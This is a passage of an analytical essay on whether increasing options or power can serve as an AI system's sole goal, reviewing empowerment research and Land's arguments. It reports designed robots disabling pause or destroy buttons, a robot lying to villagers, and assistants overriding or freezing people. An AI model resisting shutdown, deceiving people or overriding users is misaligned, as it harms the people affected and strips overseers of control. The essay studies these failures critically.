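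A better test of terminal values would offer people money to give up options they know they will never use. Suppose a woman has found all 720 items and doesn't intend to play again. The researchers offer her a small payment to let them erase her inventory, but promise to keep a public record of her achievement. If she wanted the items only to make discoveries, she should take the money. If she wants options for their own sake, she has some reason to refuse, although she might also refuse out of sentiment.

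Even a clear result would apply only to situations much like the one in the behavioral empowerment hypothesis, where people have no pressing goal. *Little Alchemy 2* attracts people who like opening up possibilities, and nothing in the game competes with that interest. Outside the game, other motives can override it, as when a player who has just created a human in the game, with 83 possible discoveries ahead of her, puts down her phone because her baby starts to cry.

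## Whether options have value of their own

The main difficulty with the claim that only options ultimately matter is that options are meant to be used. Cannell proposed that a machine could serve people well just by increasing their power. Charlie Steiner, another contributor to LessWrong, replied that such a machine would oppose people doing almost anything with that power, because they would have less of it afterwards. Byrnes likewise expected the machine to favor people accumulating resources and never spending them.

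Suppose a woman has savings of 100, which grow by 5 percent a year. If she spends nothing, she will have 1,147 after 50 years. If she spends the 5 she earns each year, she will have bought 250 worth of concerts and holidays and will still have 100. If she spends 5.48 a year, she will have bought 274 worth and have nothing left. An adviser who cared only about her options at the end of the 50 years would always tell her to spend nothing, and would then give her the same advice for the next 50.

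Cannell answered that a lot of spending only exchanges one kind of power for another. A tourist who pays for a submarine trip comes home with a good story, which helps her make friends. He admitted that an expensive meal eaten alone is different. But the adviser would approve even the submarine trip only if her new friends were likely to be more useful to her than the money.

Some choices also matter partly because they close off alternatives. A man who promises to bring up his late brother's children gives up the chance to move abroad, and if he kept that chance open, he would be promising less. A terminally ill patient who asks for an assisted death gives up every option. Cannell thinks a well-designed machine would prevent suicide, because most people who want to die would rather have relief from their suffering. That may be true, but some patients can't get relief, and several countries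 allow them to choose an assisted death.

### Letting people spend

Cannell agreed that a machine devoted purely to long-term options would sacrifice too much of the present, and he suggested several remedies. One is to have the machine maximize people's options on a fixed date, such as 2048, and give no weight to how they use them afterwards. Byrnes accepted that this would solve the specific problem he had raised.

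The woman would then receive her 1,147 after 50 years and could spend all of it. But she would have no concerts until then, and if she is 60 now, she will probably never hear one. If the date were ten years away, she would get only 163. The best date depends on how much she wants things now, and a goal that counts only options leaves that out.

Cannell also suggested making the machine as impatient as people are. This would improve some of its decisions. An impatient machine might refuse to lock her savings away for 20 years at a higher rate of interest, because she would have too little to draw on until then. But it still wouldn't let her spend. If she spends 5 at the end of the first year, she has 100 instead of 105, and less in every later year too, so the machine would prefer saving at any discount rate. The discount rate sets how much weight the machine gives to options next year compared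 with options in 30 years, but the machine gives concerts no value in any year.

His third suggestion is that the machine could learn what people want in the short term, so that concerts would count, and pursue options only for the long term. This division makes sense because any forecast of what people will want in a century is likely to be wrong, but most of the things they might want will take resources.

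This is the best of the three remedies, but it abandons the worth claim, because the machine's goals now include things that aren't options. Someone also has to describe those things, including the short-term wants of people a century from now. Byrnes suspects that if the description were good enough, the separate goal of increasing options would become unnecessary or even harmful. A machine whose goal was for people to flourish could work out that they need options.

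### Changing what people want

Byrnes and Steiner also worried that the machine would change people so that they wanted only power. In the savings example, the woman's taste for concerts and holidays costs her 1,047 by the end, so an adviser who could talk her out of it would have a strong reason to.

Cannell replied that a machine more capable than people would do better to earn wealth for them than to turn them into better earners. That is plausible, but it doesn't deal with spending, because however much the machine earns, more wealth will be left if nobody wants to spend it.

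He also pointed out that the machine has to preserve people's identities, or it would be increasing somebody else's options. Steiner thought this would only limit the machine's search. It would still look for the most power-hungry creature that counted as the same person. He compared people's values to rivers that run into the same ocean, where nobody can tell which river the water came from.

In Byrnes's example, a futuristic system of automatic contracts coordinates people better than friendship does. A machine sets up the contracts and removes people's feelings of trust and affection, which they no longer need. Everyone becomes more powerful. Byrnes would still consider this a terrible outcome, but anyone who thinks only options matter has to call it progress.

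### Flexibility when tastes may change

Sensible people do pay for options they may never use. The economist David Kreps explained why in 1979 by studying choices between menus, where someone picks a menu now and an item from it later. He proved that if a person's choices meet two conditions, we can describe her as though she were unsure of her future tastes. The first condition is that adding an item never makes a menu worse. The second is, roughly, that an item that adds nothing to a small menu also adds nothing to a larger menu containing the small one. The value of a menu is then

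value of menu M = sum over moods s of p(s) × [ highest u(b, s) among the items b in M ]

Here p(s) is the probability that she will be in mood *s*, and u(b, s) is how much she would enjoy item *b* in that mood.

For example, a woman is booking a cottage for the summer. There is a 60 percent chance she will want to swim and a 40 percent chance she will want to climb. Doing what she feels like is worth 10 to her, and doing the other thing is worth 2. A cottage by the sea is worth 6.8 on average, one in the mountains 5.2, and one near both 10. The option of climbing therefore adds 3.2 to the value of the cottage by the sea. If she knew she would want to swim, the option would add nothing.

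This formula resembles Turner's POWER, with moods in place of randomly drawn goals. In both, an option matters only because someone might have a use for it.

Kreps's theorem doesn't prove that people value options only as means, however. Imagine a man who always prefers the menu with the most items, whatever they are. He meets both conditions, and the formula represents him as someone who will want exactly one item and has no idea which. We can't tell from his choices whether he is unsure of his tastes or likes having options. But if he knew exactly what he was going to order and still paid extra for a longer menu, he would apparently value having options for its own sake.

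People also sometimes prefer fewer options. Someone trying to quit smoking may want a house with no cigarettes in it, which violates Kreps's first condition. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer later developed a theory of such choices, in which an extra option can make a menu worse by tempting people. A defender of the worth claim could say that the smoker gives up one option to protect more important ones, such as being able to climb stairs at 70. That is often true, but the defender then needs a way to decide which options are more important.

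### Freedom and capabilities

The philosopher Ian Carter argues that freedom has value independent of the particular things it allows people to do. Money has this kind of value, since it is worth having even if you don't know what you will buy. But money is a means, so freedom could have independent value without being good for its own sake. One reason to want freedom in general is that nobody knows which freedoms will turn out to be useful. This extends Kreps's point from uncertainty about tastes to human ignorance of every kind.

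Other philosophers, including Ronald Dworkin, deny that people have any reason to want freedom in general, as opposed to particular freedoms such as free speech. Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had far fewer traffic lights. Traffic lights stop a city's drivers many times a day, whereas many people never worship in public. If we simply counted the acts each country prevented, Albania might rank as freer.

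People seem to judge how free a country is by how much each freedom matters, and crossing a junction without waiting doesn't matter much. Someone who defends counting options can reply that Albania's government prevented much more than worship, but hardly anyone needs the full count to decide which country was freer.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gives a better reason to think that options can matter even when nobody will use them. He distinguishes what people actually do and are, such as being well fed, from their capabilities, the things they are able to do and be. A man on a religious fast may eat as little as a man in a famine. But the first man's hunger is a fast because he could eat, so he needs that option even if he is certain he will never take it.

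So some options are part of what people value, not just a means to it. This supports a modest version of the worth claim, but not the version on which nothing else matters. The fasting man needs the option of eating because he cares about his religion, but he would lose nothing if someone took away his option of eating gravel.

Sen also criticized attempts to measure freedom by counting options. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu had shown that three simple assumptions lead to ranking menus by the number of items on them. By this measure, a choice among three terrible jobs offers as much freedom as a choice among three excellent ones. Sen thought any sensible measure must account for what people have reason to value.

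Sen declined to draw up a fixed list of capabilities. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up one with ten headings, including bodily health, emotions, play, and living with and for other people. Someone who accepts her theory can say that society should aim to give people options, but has to explain which options by naming much the same things as Frankena did.

### Nietzsche's will to power

Friedrich Nietzsche suggested that a single drive, the will to power, might lie behind everything living things do. In *The Antichrist*, he describes the good as whatever increases the feeling of power, and happiness as the feeling of gaining power and overcoming resistance. This looks like a theory with only one value. Scholars disagree about how literally he meant it, partly because some of his boldest statements come from notebooks he never published.

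Nietzsche wrote that a living thing wants above all to discharge its strength, and that self-preservation is only one of the results. Power in this sense is very different from a large stock of unused options, and he would consider an adviser who never lets anyone spend sickly.

The philosopher Bernard Reginster interprets the will to power as a desire to overcome resistance. On this reading, a mountaineer wants the climb to be hard. Flying to any summit by helicopter would give her many more options, but it would remove the difficulty she wants to overcome.

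Reginster's reading also explains why the will to power can't be anyone's only desire. A rock face resists the mountaineer only because she is trying to get to the top. A creature that wanted only to overcome resistance would have nothing to attempt, so it would never meet resistance. It would need other aims first, such as reaching summits or writing symphonies, and those aims would determine what its life was like.

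### Land's argument

The philosopher Nick Land goes further than Nietzsche. He attacks the orthogonality thesis, which Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* defines as the claim that there can be arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal. If aliens offered us a million dollars for each paperclip, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. A mind that simply wanted paperclips could do the same reasoning without the money. The strong form of the thesis holds that creating such a mind involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving its goal.

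Land starts from instrumental convergence, which many supporters of the thesis accept. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to do certain things, such as improve themselves, unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency. Others see self-improvement, self-preservation and the pursuit of resources as means, but Land thinks they are the only final ends. In a passage that *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes, he rejects the idea that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they come from outside it.

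He has two main arguments. The first is that nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating something that began as a means. The second is that an intelligence that works only on becoming more intelligent will, he thinks, beat any rival that also has to serve some outside purpose.

This is the strongest form of the reduction because it has an answer to the spending objection. If gaining power is the final end, there is nothing else to spend power on, and a machine that accumulates it forever is achieving that end. The LessWrong post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, by lumpenspace, ends with this idea. Lumpenspace doesn't expect a real superintelligence to use the stars for paperclips when it could use them to gain "higher capacity for spending stars".

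Lumpenspace's version is more careful than Land's. Lumpenspace grants that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't make anyone kind, and denies only that a machine that keeps reflecting on and improving itself is likely to stay devoted to a trivial goal from its training. As the machine's understanding of physics changes, it has to keep working out what "paperclip" refers to, and a rival without that burden may outcompete it. Human drives also changed as people learned more. For example, an urge to explore the next valley became a wish to map the radiation left over from the early universe.

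*Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* makes a similar argument and compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. A small disturbance will eventually knock the pencil over, and it won't right itself.

### Whether the hoarder would win

Suppose two machines start with equal resources and grow at the same rate, except that one turns 1 percent of its resources into paperclips every year. After 500 years, it has less than 1 percent as much as the other. If competition is this relentless, a machine that diverts even a small share of its resources to paperclips will not survive.

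But a patient paperclip maximizer would invest everything, just as its rival does, and make no paperclips until it had won. Until then, competition wouldn't weaken it relative to its rival. Lumpenspace replies that it matters whether a machine's motives survive reflection and surprises, as well as whether it can postpone its goal. That may be a real disadvantage for the paperclip maximizer, but a machine that can manage a galaxy would probably have little trouble remembering what a paperclip is.

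Lumpenspace grants that much depends on whether a machine with a foolish goal could win once, early on, and then prevent any rival from arising. Lumpenspace answers that holding on to so much territory would demand great intelligence, since the machine would have to repair itself, control its descendants and anticipate new threats. The machine would need intelligence for all this, but it could still want intelligence only as a means, as the shopper wanted her car keys.

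One reader doubted that competition favours intelligence. The reader argued that ants are very successful because they suit their surroundings, and that if small, simple agents could copy themselves using almost no resources, huge numbers of them might beat a few clever ones. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe and that we could change their environment whenever we liked. This is a fair answer about ants, but it doesn't show what would happen among machines that copy and steal each other's methods much faster than animals evolve.

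Another reader observed that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, including exploring different branches of mathematics and becoming different kinds of mind. So even if Land is right about who wins, his theory leaves open most of what the winner's universe would contain.

### What survives and what is worth wanting

Land forecasts that only agents that pursue power for its own sake will survive. Even if this is correct, it doesn't follow that power is the only thing worth wanting, just as the fact that all patients eventually die doesn't make death the aim of medicine.

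Survival is also a poor guide to value because so many things survive. The malaria parasite has done very well under natural selection. Land's admirers could reply that parasites are a dead end and only intelligence keeps opening up new possibilities. But then they are judging by intelligence rather than survival, and they need a separate reason to think intelligence is good.

The historical argument has a similar gap. Perhaps every final value did begin as a means, but that doesn't show that it is still only a means. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them could fly, yet eagles now use their wing feathers to fly. If affection for friends began as a way to get help and people now want friends for their own sake, then a new final value has evolved, as Land's own account of exaggerated means describes.

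Many philosophers think that an evolutionary origin gives us reason to distrust a value. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that undermines them. For example, selection may have made people favour their own group because this helped their ancestors win fights, whether or not outsiders matter less. If that argument works against group loyalty, it should work at least as well against the love of power, which helped our ancestors win the same fights. So Land can't dismiss other values because they evolved and then count evolution in favour of his own.

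One way out is to refuse to justify the value at all. Triple Ampersand's polemic *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) warns about positions that make themselves immune to reasons. That charge would be unfair to lumpenspace's forecast, because lumpenspace lists observations that would count against it, such as capable AI models that keep their original goals as their understanding of the world changes. But these observations all concern which goals will last, and none of them could show that a future devoted to gaining intelligence would be bad.

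Lumpenspace takes Yudkowsky's fragility argument more seriously than any other objection. Lumpenspace concedes that human values in their present form may well be fragile, but argues that such a future might still be good because minds very unlike ours might produce understanding, beauty and richer forms of thought. Yudkowsky might even agree, since he would be happy with strange beings whose aims we can't follow. But people who find this future attractive are imagining that it contains understanding and beauty. If a machine kept gaining power forever and produced neither, they would have little reason to prefer it to one that makes paperclips.

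## Machines built to increase people's options

Cannell proposes that a machine could serve people just by increasing their power. The argument starts from instrumental convergence, which here means that nearly everyone needs health, money, knowledge and freedom, whatever they want to do. A machine that supplies these things should therefore help nearly everyone, and its makers would never have to write down what people want.

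Machines built to increase people's options can work even if human values are complex. A woman who wants to restore old clocks and her brother who wants to raise goats have very different goals, but both will do better with good health and some savings. The proposal assumes only that options help with most of what people want, which even someone who thinks Frankena's list is far too short can accept.

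Cannell argues that at least one of these statements must be true:

1. In realistic surroundings, agents with different goals do not converge on seeking power.
2. Even a rough drive for power would be useless to an advanced machine.
3. Such a machine will not learn to model itself and other agents.
4. A machine devoted to people differs from a selfish one only in whose power it increases.

He rejects the first three, which leaves the fourth. He thinks a selfish machine has to predict how much power it would have in different futures, and that engineers could instead use the same machinery to predict how much power people would have. He infers that nearly any technical obstacle to building the helpful machine would also prevent building the selfish one.

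This symmetry is weaker than it looks. A selfish machine needs no built-in drive for power, because a machine with almost any goal can work out that power would be useful. But a machine will reliably increase *people's* power only if someone has made that its goal, and Byrnes doubts that anyone knows how to do so. He has a concept of empowerment, but no idea how to spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. He also points out that someone who dislikes seeing others helpless can help them, avoid thinking about them, or stop regarding them as people who matter. Cannell replies that he means a built-in formula, not a learned concept, and that a selfish machine would also have to connect its formula to what it knows about the world.

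Even if engineers can build the machine, people may not like what it does. Cannell relies on a strong form of convergence. He thinks that over long enough periods the best plans for almost all reasonable goals follow nearly the same path, and that increasing power means following that path. Tarsney's result about the traveller's two passes counts against this. Convergence gives a machine reason to keep people alive, but it doesn't determine whether they would be better off in a city or on a farm, and people care a great deal about such choices.

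Cannell also accepts that, on his view, helpful and selfish machines would both begin by gathering power, because power helps a machine to serve others as well as itself. People therefore couldn't tell from a machine's words or early actions which kind they had built. He suggests testing machines in simulated worlds and examining how they work inside.

### Copilots, doors and tunnels

In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), Yuqing Du and colleagues tested the idea in a game about landing a spacecraft. They gave a software copilot a reward that combined the game's reward with an estimate of the pilot's empowerment, based on how widely the results of random actions varied. The copilot steadied the craft and helped people land when empowerment had a suitable weight, but when the weight was too high it overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can still go almost anywhere.

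Cannell blamed the copilot's hovering on the shortness of the game. In a realistic version, a hovering craft would run out of fuel and the crew would die, so a copilot that looked far enough ahead would land. He is probably right about that case. But such a copilot would land only because hovering would eventually leave the pilot with fewer options than landing. If fuel were unlimited, it would keep hovering even when the pilot wanted to land.

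Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues (2021) gave an assistant the goal of increasing the number of places a "leader" could reach, without telling it what the leader wanted. In a small grid world, the assistant opened a door for the leader. In another test, the leader wanted a large reward at the end of a tunnel. The assistant got out of the way if it planned far enough ahead, but blocked the entrance if it planned only a short way ahead, because a tunnel offers few places to go in the next few steps. In a simulated game of tag, assistants had to protect the leader from pursuers. Those that increased the leader's choices did better than those with direct supervision, perhaps because the number of choices gave them more frequent feedback.

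Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) made the calculation easier to scale up by using a measure they call effective empowerment. It counts only the influence of the actions a person tends to take, so someone who always leaves a lamp on has no effective empowerment over it. A machine therefore gets no credit for protecting an option that a person never uses, such as the fasting man's option of eating.

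### Leaving decisions to the programmer

These three projects used simple grids or games. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code. Such assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well and then goes wrong, and a programmer who accepts it has to find and fix the part based on a wrong guess. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops when the programmer has a decision to make.

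They trained it on finished programs, without asking anyone to rate its suggestions. They cut each program at a random point and had a language model estimate how likely the real continuation was, given only the text before the cut. They then selected the longest continuation that met this condition:

−log₂ p(continuation, given the text so far) < η

Here *p* is the estimated probability of the whole continuation, and η is a limit the researchers choose. The assistant learned to write that continuation and then stop.

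Suppose the next three words of a program have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. The first two together have a probability of 0.86, but all three together have only 0.34. At η = 0.32, the assistant learns to write a continuation only if its probability is above 0.80, so it writes the first two words and leaves the third to the programmer.

Predictable actions provide little empowerment because they carry little information about the future. If everyone would type the same closing bracket, typing it gives a programmer no influence over how the program turns out. Ellis and colleagues show that the unpredictability of someone's next word sets an upper limit on that word's effective empowerment.

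However, the method leaves people the unpredictable choices, which are not always the ones that matter. An upper limit can be far above the real figure. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does. Treating an important decision as obvious can do more harm, and the assistant may do this if most programs would use "less than" at some point but this one needs "less than or equal to".

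Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants with another language model in the role of the programmer. The same model had also written the training programs. In each round, the simulated programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers used 554 problems from programming competitions and allowed up to 50 rounds for each.

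The simulated programmer solved more problems with the new assistants than with any alternative, including untrained assistants and ones trained to write continuations of a fixed or random length. On average, its success rate was 192 percent higher than with an assistant trained by ordinary imitation. In the closest comparison, the programmer accepted an untrained assistant's short suggestions about as often as the new assistant's, but produced fewer correct programs with them.

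The researchers also wanted to count the effort of checking suggestions, so they gave each correct program a score of

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

and each incorrect one a score of zero. A programmer who reads 1,000 suggested tokens and writes 200 gets 0.82 for a correct program. If she has to read 3,000, she gets 0.67. The new assistants did best on this score too.

Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. They worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone, and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant was trained with the new method, and the other was the same language model without that training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens.

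| | New assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 people (78%) said they would enjoy using the new assistant more, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The reported probability of 0.015 counts only results that favour the new assistant, and including equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles it to 0.03. Eleven people found the new assistant's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be due to chance.

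These results support an assistant that interrupts less, but they don't yet show that people liked it because of empowerment. The new assistant showed them only about a third as much text, and they might have been just as happy with any assistant that made fewer and shorter suggestions. The simulations included alternatives with short suggestions, but the study with people compared only these two assistants. It also measured what people liked, accepted and deleted, not whether they wrote more programs that worked.

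The version that people used was also trained on much less obvious text. Its limit was η = 4, which allows continuations with a probability as low as 6 percent. Ten tokens that are each 76 percent likely have a combined probability about that low, so the text needn't have been surprising at any one point. But it could contain several small decisions that the programmer might have made differently.

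### Counting the goals a person can reach

A machine that acts in the world among many people cannot leave most questions about power to its user, as an assistant that completes code can. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham have designed a goal for such a machine. They presented it in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and extended it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), where they derived most of its form from explicit requirements.

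Their robot has no task of its own and never estimates what anyone actually wants. But it needs a model of how the world works and of how people would behave if they had each of many possible goals. It uses this model to calculate power in several steps.

It starts with a single goal, which is a set of situations a person might want to be in. If she is already in one of them, her capability for that goal is 1. Otherwise it is

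C(goal, now) = γ × average of C(goal, next step)

where γ is a discount rate. Her capability is therefore roughly the probability that she will attain the goal, and it is lower the longer she has to wait. Turner's POWER assumes that a person follows the best possible plan, but Heitzig and Potham use the plan she would probably follow, including her mistakes and her expectations about other people.

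Next, the robot combines all her possible goals into one figure, measured in bits:

I = log₂ [ sum over goals of C(goal)² ]

If she can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 2 and she has 1 bit of power. If she can instead choose between two coin tosses, which lead to four different outcomes in all, her capability for each outcome is 1/2. The sum is then four times 1/4, or 1, and she has 0 bits. Squaring the capabilities makes reliable options count for more than unreliable ones.

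Because the robot allows for people's mistakes, it doesn't always add options. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is 20 times as likely to pick the item she wants as any other single item. With 5 items, she has 1.80 bits of power. With 19 she has 2.40, but with 100 she has only 1.50, because she usually picks something she didn't want. The robot would offer her about 19, while a machine that maximized ordinary empowerment would keep adding items.

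### Power shared among people and over time

The robot then has to combine everyone's power. Heitzig and Potham don't simply add it up, because a machine could then take nearly all of one person's options and give another person more. Their formula is

P = −log₂ [ sum over people of 2^(−ξ × I) ]

where ξ sets how strongly the robot avoids inequality. With ξ = 1, two people who have 3 bits each give a total of 2. If one has 2 bits and the other 4, the total falls to 1.68.

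These machines are designed to be especially reluctant to take away a person's last choice between two things. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, which is one such choice, and the machine could take away one person's bit to help the other. With ξ = 1, no gain to the other person would be large enough to make up for the loss.

That protection fails as soon as two others can benefit. If three people have 1 bit each, the robot can increase P by leaving one with no choice at all, provided the other two each end up with more than 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham show that ξ has to rise with the number of possible beneficiaries. To protect one person's last choice against gains to 8 billion others, ξ would have to be about 33. The robot would then give almost no weight to anything except the power of whoever had least. Neither the lower nor the higher setting looks obviously right, and users can't work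 out from a formula which to prefer.

The robot treats time and risk in much the same way. It gives later power less weight and prefers steady power to a shortage followed by a surplus. For instance, it would rather give someone 2 bits of power today and 2 tomorrow than 1 today and 3 tomorrow, unless other differences outweigh this preference. It also prefers a guaranteed result to a gamble with the same average.

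Finally, the robot maximizes the result only softly, choosing better actions more often but not always the best one. In the 2026 version, if the setting for this is 5, the robot is 32 times as likely to choose an action that scores one bit higher than another. The measure will almost certainly miss some important aspect of power, and Heitzig and Potham hope that a robot that doesn't fully maximize it will do less harm. Soft maximization helps with small errors, but it gives little protection if the measure overrates a terrible action by 10 bits, which makes that action about a million billion times as likely as it should be, relative to the others.

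### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham derive some reassuring behaviour from the formula. The robot makes binding promises about how it will respond to instructions, because people can plan better if they know what it will do. It tends to follow useful social norms for the same reason, and it usually splits resources equally. It also checks an instruction before doing something irreversible.

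In one example, a person makes a mistake 10 percent of the time and cares slightly less about results that take longer. If the robot obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89. Asking her to confirm once raises this to 0.964, but asking twice lowers it to 0.958, so the robot should ask once. (For similar settings, the answer in the 2025 paper was twice, but the formula in the newer paper gives once.) The robot asks only because people make mistakes. It wouldn't need her permission to help her in ways she hadn't mentioned, whereas one reader of Cannell's proposal wanted a machine to offer its help and wait for an answer.

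The results about switching the robot off are more worrying. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. In most cases it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. It leaves both working only if it estimates that anyone is very unlikely to press the destroy button.

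The robot may also disable the pause button. In one calculation, where a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it, the robot removes the button if it expects to be paused more than about one time in eleven. This defeats much of the purpose of an off switch, because people would most want to destroy a robot whose model of them was badly wrong, and that robot would use the same model to judge whether they could do without it.

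A machine built to increase people's options might also deceive them. Suppose everyone in a village would help repair a bridge if they thought the others would help, but most privately intend to stay home. A robot that told each villager the rest were coming could leave them all with more options. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for giving people false beliefs about each other. They aren't sure such effects are undesirable, since the robot produces them only when they increase human power as the formula measures it. Many people would object to the lie anyway, so they would want honesty included in the robot's goal separately.

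The robot might also gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. To stop people from depending on it too much, its makers could have it assume that it may break down or turn against them at any time.

Very little of this has been tested in practice. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment, a simulated person stood behind a locked door in a small grid. The robot had to fetch a key, unlock the door and move aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. It learned to do so in all five training runs. Since only one person was present, the experiment couldn't test whether the robot would share power fairly among several people. The experiment also had no pause button and gave the robot no opportunity to deceive anyone.

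The 2026 paper is purely theoretical, and some of its predictions, including those about norms and deception, are unproven. Its exact calculations work only for worlds small enough to analyze state by state. Heitzig and Potham leave larger worlds to a companion paper and call for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail. They worry, for instance, that a robot could adopt a convenient but inaccurate model in which people appear more powerful than they are.

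### When one person's helper gets in another's way

Someone who buys a personal assistant will probably want it to increase their own options, not everyone's. An assistant that books the best meeting rooms for a manager leaves fewer for the manager's colleagues, even though nobody intended to harm them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in simulated five-by-five grids.

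Each grid contained a user, a bystander and an assistant, and walls and boxes that could block the way. The user and the bystander each headed for a goal square and got a new goal whenever they reached it. The assistant learned either to increase the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it, and neither aim included the bystander.

The researchers also varied what the assistant could do and generated 100 layouts for each version. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than it would have had if the assistant had acted at random.

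| What the assistant could do | Increasing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

An assistant trying to get the user to a particular square repeatedly froze the bystander when it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The assistant that pursued empowerment assumed in its calculations that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

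The lower figures are harder to interpret because the definition counts any loss, however small. If Yang and colleagues applied it strictly, an assistant that helped or hurt the bystander by chance would score about 50 percent. On that reading, the assistant that could move any box and pursued the user's empowerment left the bystander at least as well off as a random assistant did in more than two thirds of layouts. The figures also depend on how the researchers generated the layouts, since they started the user where boxes could trap it.

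Still, the recordings show several ways a harmless aim can hurt someone. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them sometimes ended up standing on the bystander's goal square for the rest of the run. Another could easily have moved the box that trapped the bystander in a corner, but left it there because the user would never need to go to that corner.

The obvious remedy is to have the assistant increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 layouts where an agent also had to collect a key before entering its goal. An assistant that served only the user's empowerment had reduced the bystander's in 106 of them, a far higher rate than before, which confirms how much the layout matters. Increasing the sum instead raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.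 The bystander also reached its goals more often, but the user did so less often.

The user's loss isn't necessarily a fault, because two people who need the same doorway can't both use it whenever they like. But buyers might not choose an assistant that treats every stranger as their equal. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight and say there is no correct answer about whom to favour. The assistant also has to know what each bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

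### The choices that come back

The proposal was attractive because nobody would have to describe human values. Its users can leave out a lot, such as one person's love of clocks and another's love of goats. But Heitzig and Potham's formula has seven adjustable numbers, and the people who set them have to answer some of the questions about values that they hoped to avoid.

One question is whose options count. Cannell expects a machine with a broad idea of agency to serve animals too, and perhaps aliens or even the dead, and he thinks this broad target would hold up better over time. He grants that a machine serving only a fixed group of people might try to end reproduction, presumably because children use resources that the group could have had. Heitzig and Potham expect disputes about who counts as human and how to compare populations of different sizes.

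The period over which options are counted matters as much as whose options are counted. A boy who stays home from school has more choices that afternoon but fewer when he is thirty. Franzmeyer's assistant blocked a tunnel because it looked only a few steps ahead, but looking very far ahead leads to the adviser who never lets anyone spend. Heitzig and Potham use one discount rate for how soon a person can attain her goals and another for the weight the robot gives to her power in later years, but the idea of power doesn't determine either rate.

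Someone also has to decide which goals to count and how finely to divide them. Suppose a robot counts each of 1,000 shades a woman could paint her kitchen as a separate goal, but counts a visit from her sister as only one, and she is certain to achieve whichever goal she chooses. By the formula, losing her sister's visits would reduce her power by about 0.001 bits, while losing every shade but one would reduce it by almost 9. Heitzig and Potham recognize that such divisions can distort the measure. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, which would remove one arbitrary choice, but the kitchen would still have 1,000 possible states, one for each shade.

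They also suggest that a robot could start with no idea of what people want, learn it gradually, and give more weight to the goals people probably have. This would put her sister ahead of the paint. It would also give the robot a model of human values, which the original proposal was meant to avoid.

Harmful options raise a similar problem. A kitchen knife lets its owner cook or stab someone. Heitzig and Potham's robot would weigh what he gains against the power that he or others might lose, and would hand him the knife only if it thought he probably wouldn't misuse it. This seems sensible, but the robot objects to a stabbing only because the victim can do less afterwards. If it secretly read a woman's diary and never acted on what it learned, she would lose at most the goal of keeping her diary private, one out of an enormous number.

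## Teaching machines human values from examples

Developers can train a language model without writing out what people value. The model learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. The complexity of human values is less of an obstacle to this method than to writing a goal by hand, because a model can learn things that are too long to write down. But a model that can recognize good outcomes won't necessarily pursue them, and it may misjudge outcomes that nobody has checked.

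### The mother in the burning building

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes the older worry, about goals that people write themselves. In its example, a man in a wheelchair has an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time unless the outcome he specifies occurs. His mother is inside a burning building. The device can't take instructions in English, so he shows it her photograph and makes resets less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, away from the centre.

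The device only changes the odds. Suppose that without it there is a 1 in 100 chance that a rescuer carries her 20 metres from the centre, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that an explosion throws her 60 metres. If every extra 10 metres makes a future ten times as likely to escape a reset, the explosion's odds relative to the rescue rise by a factor of 10,000, making it ten times as likely as the rescue.

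The man could forbid explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. He also wants her unhurt and not terrified, and he would rather the family dog survived. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

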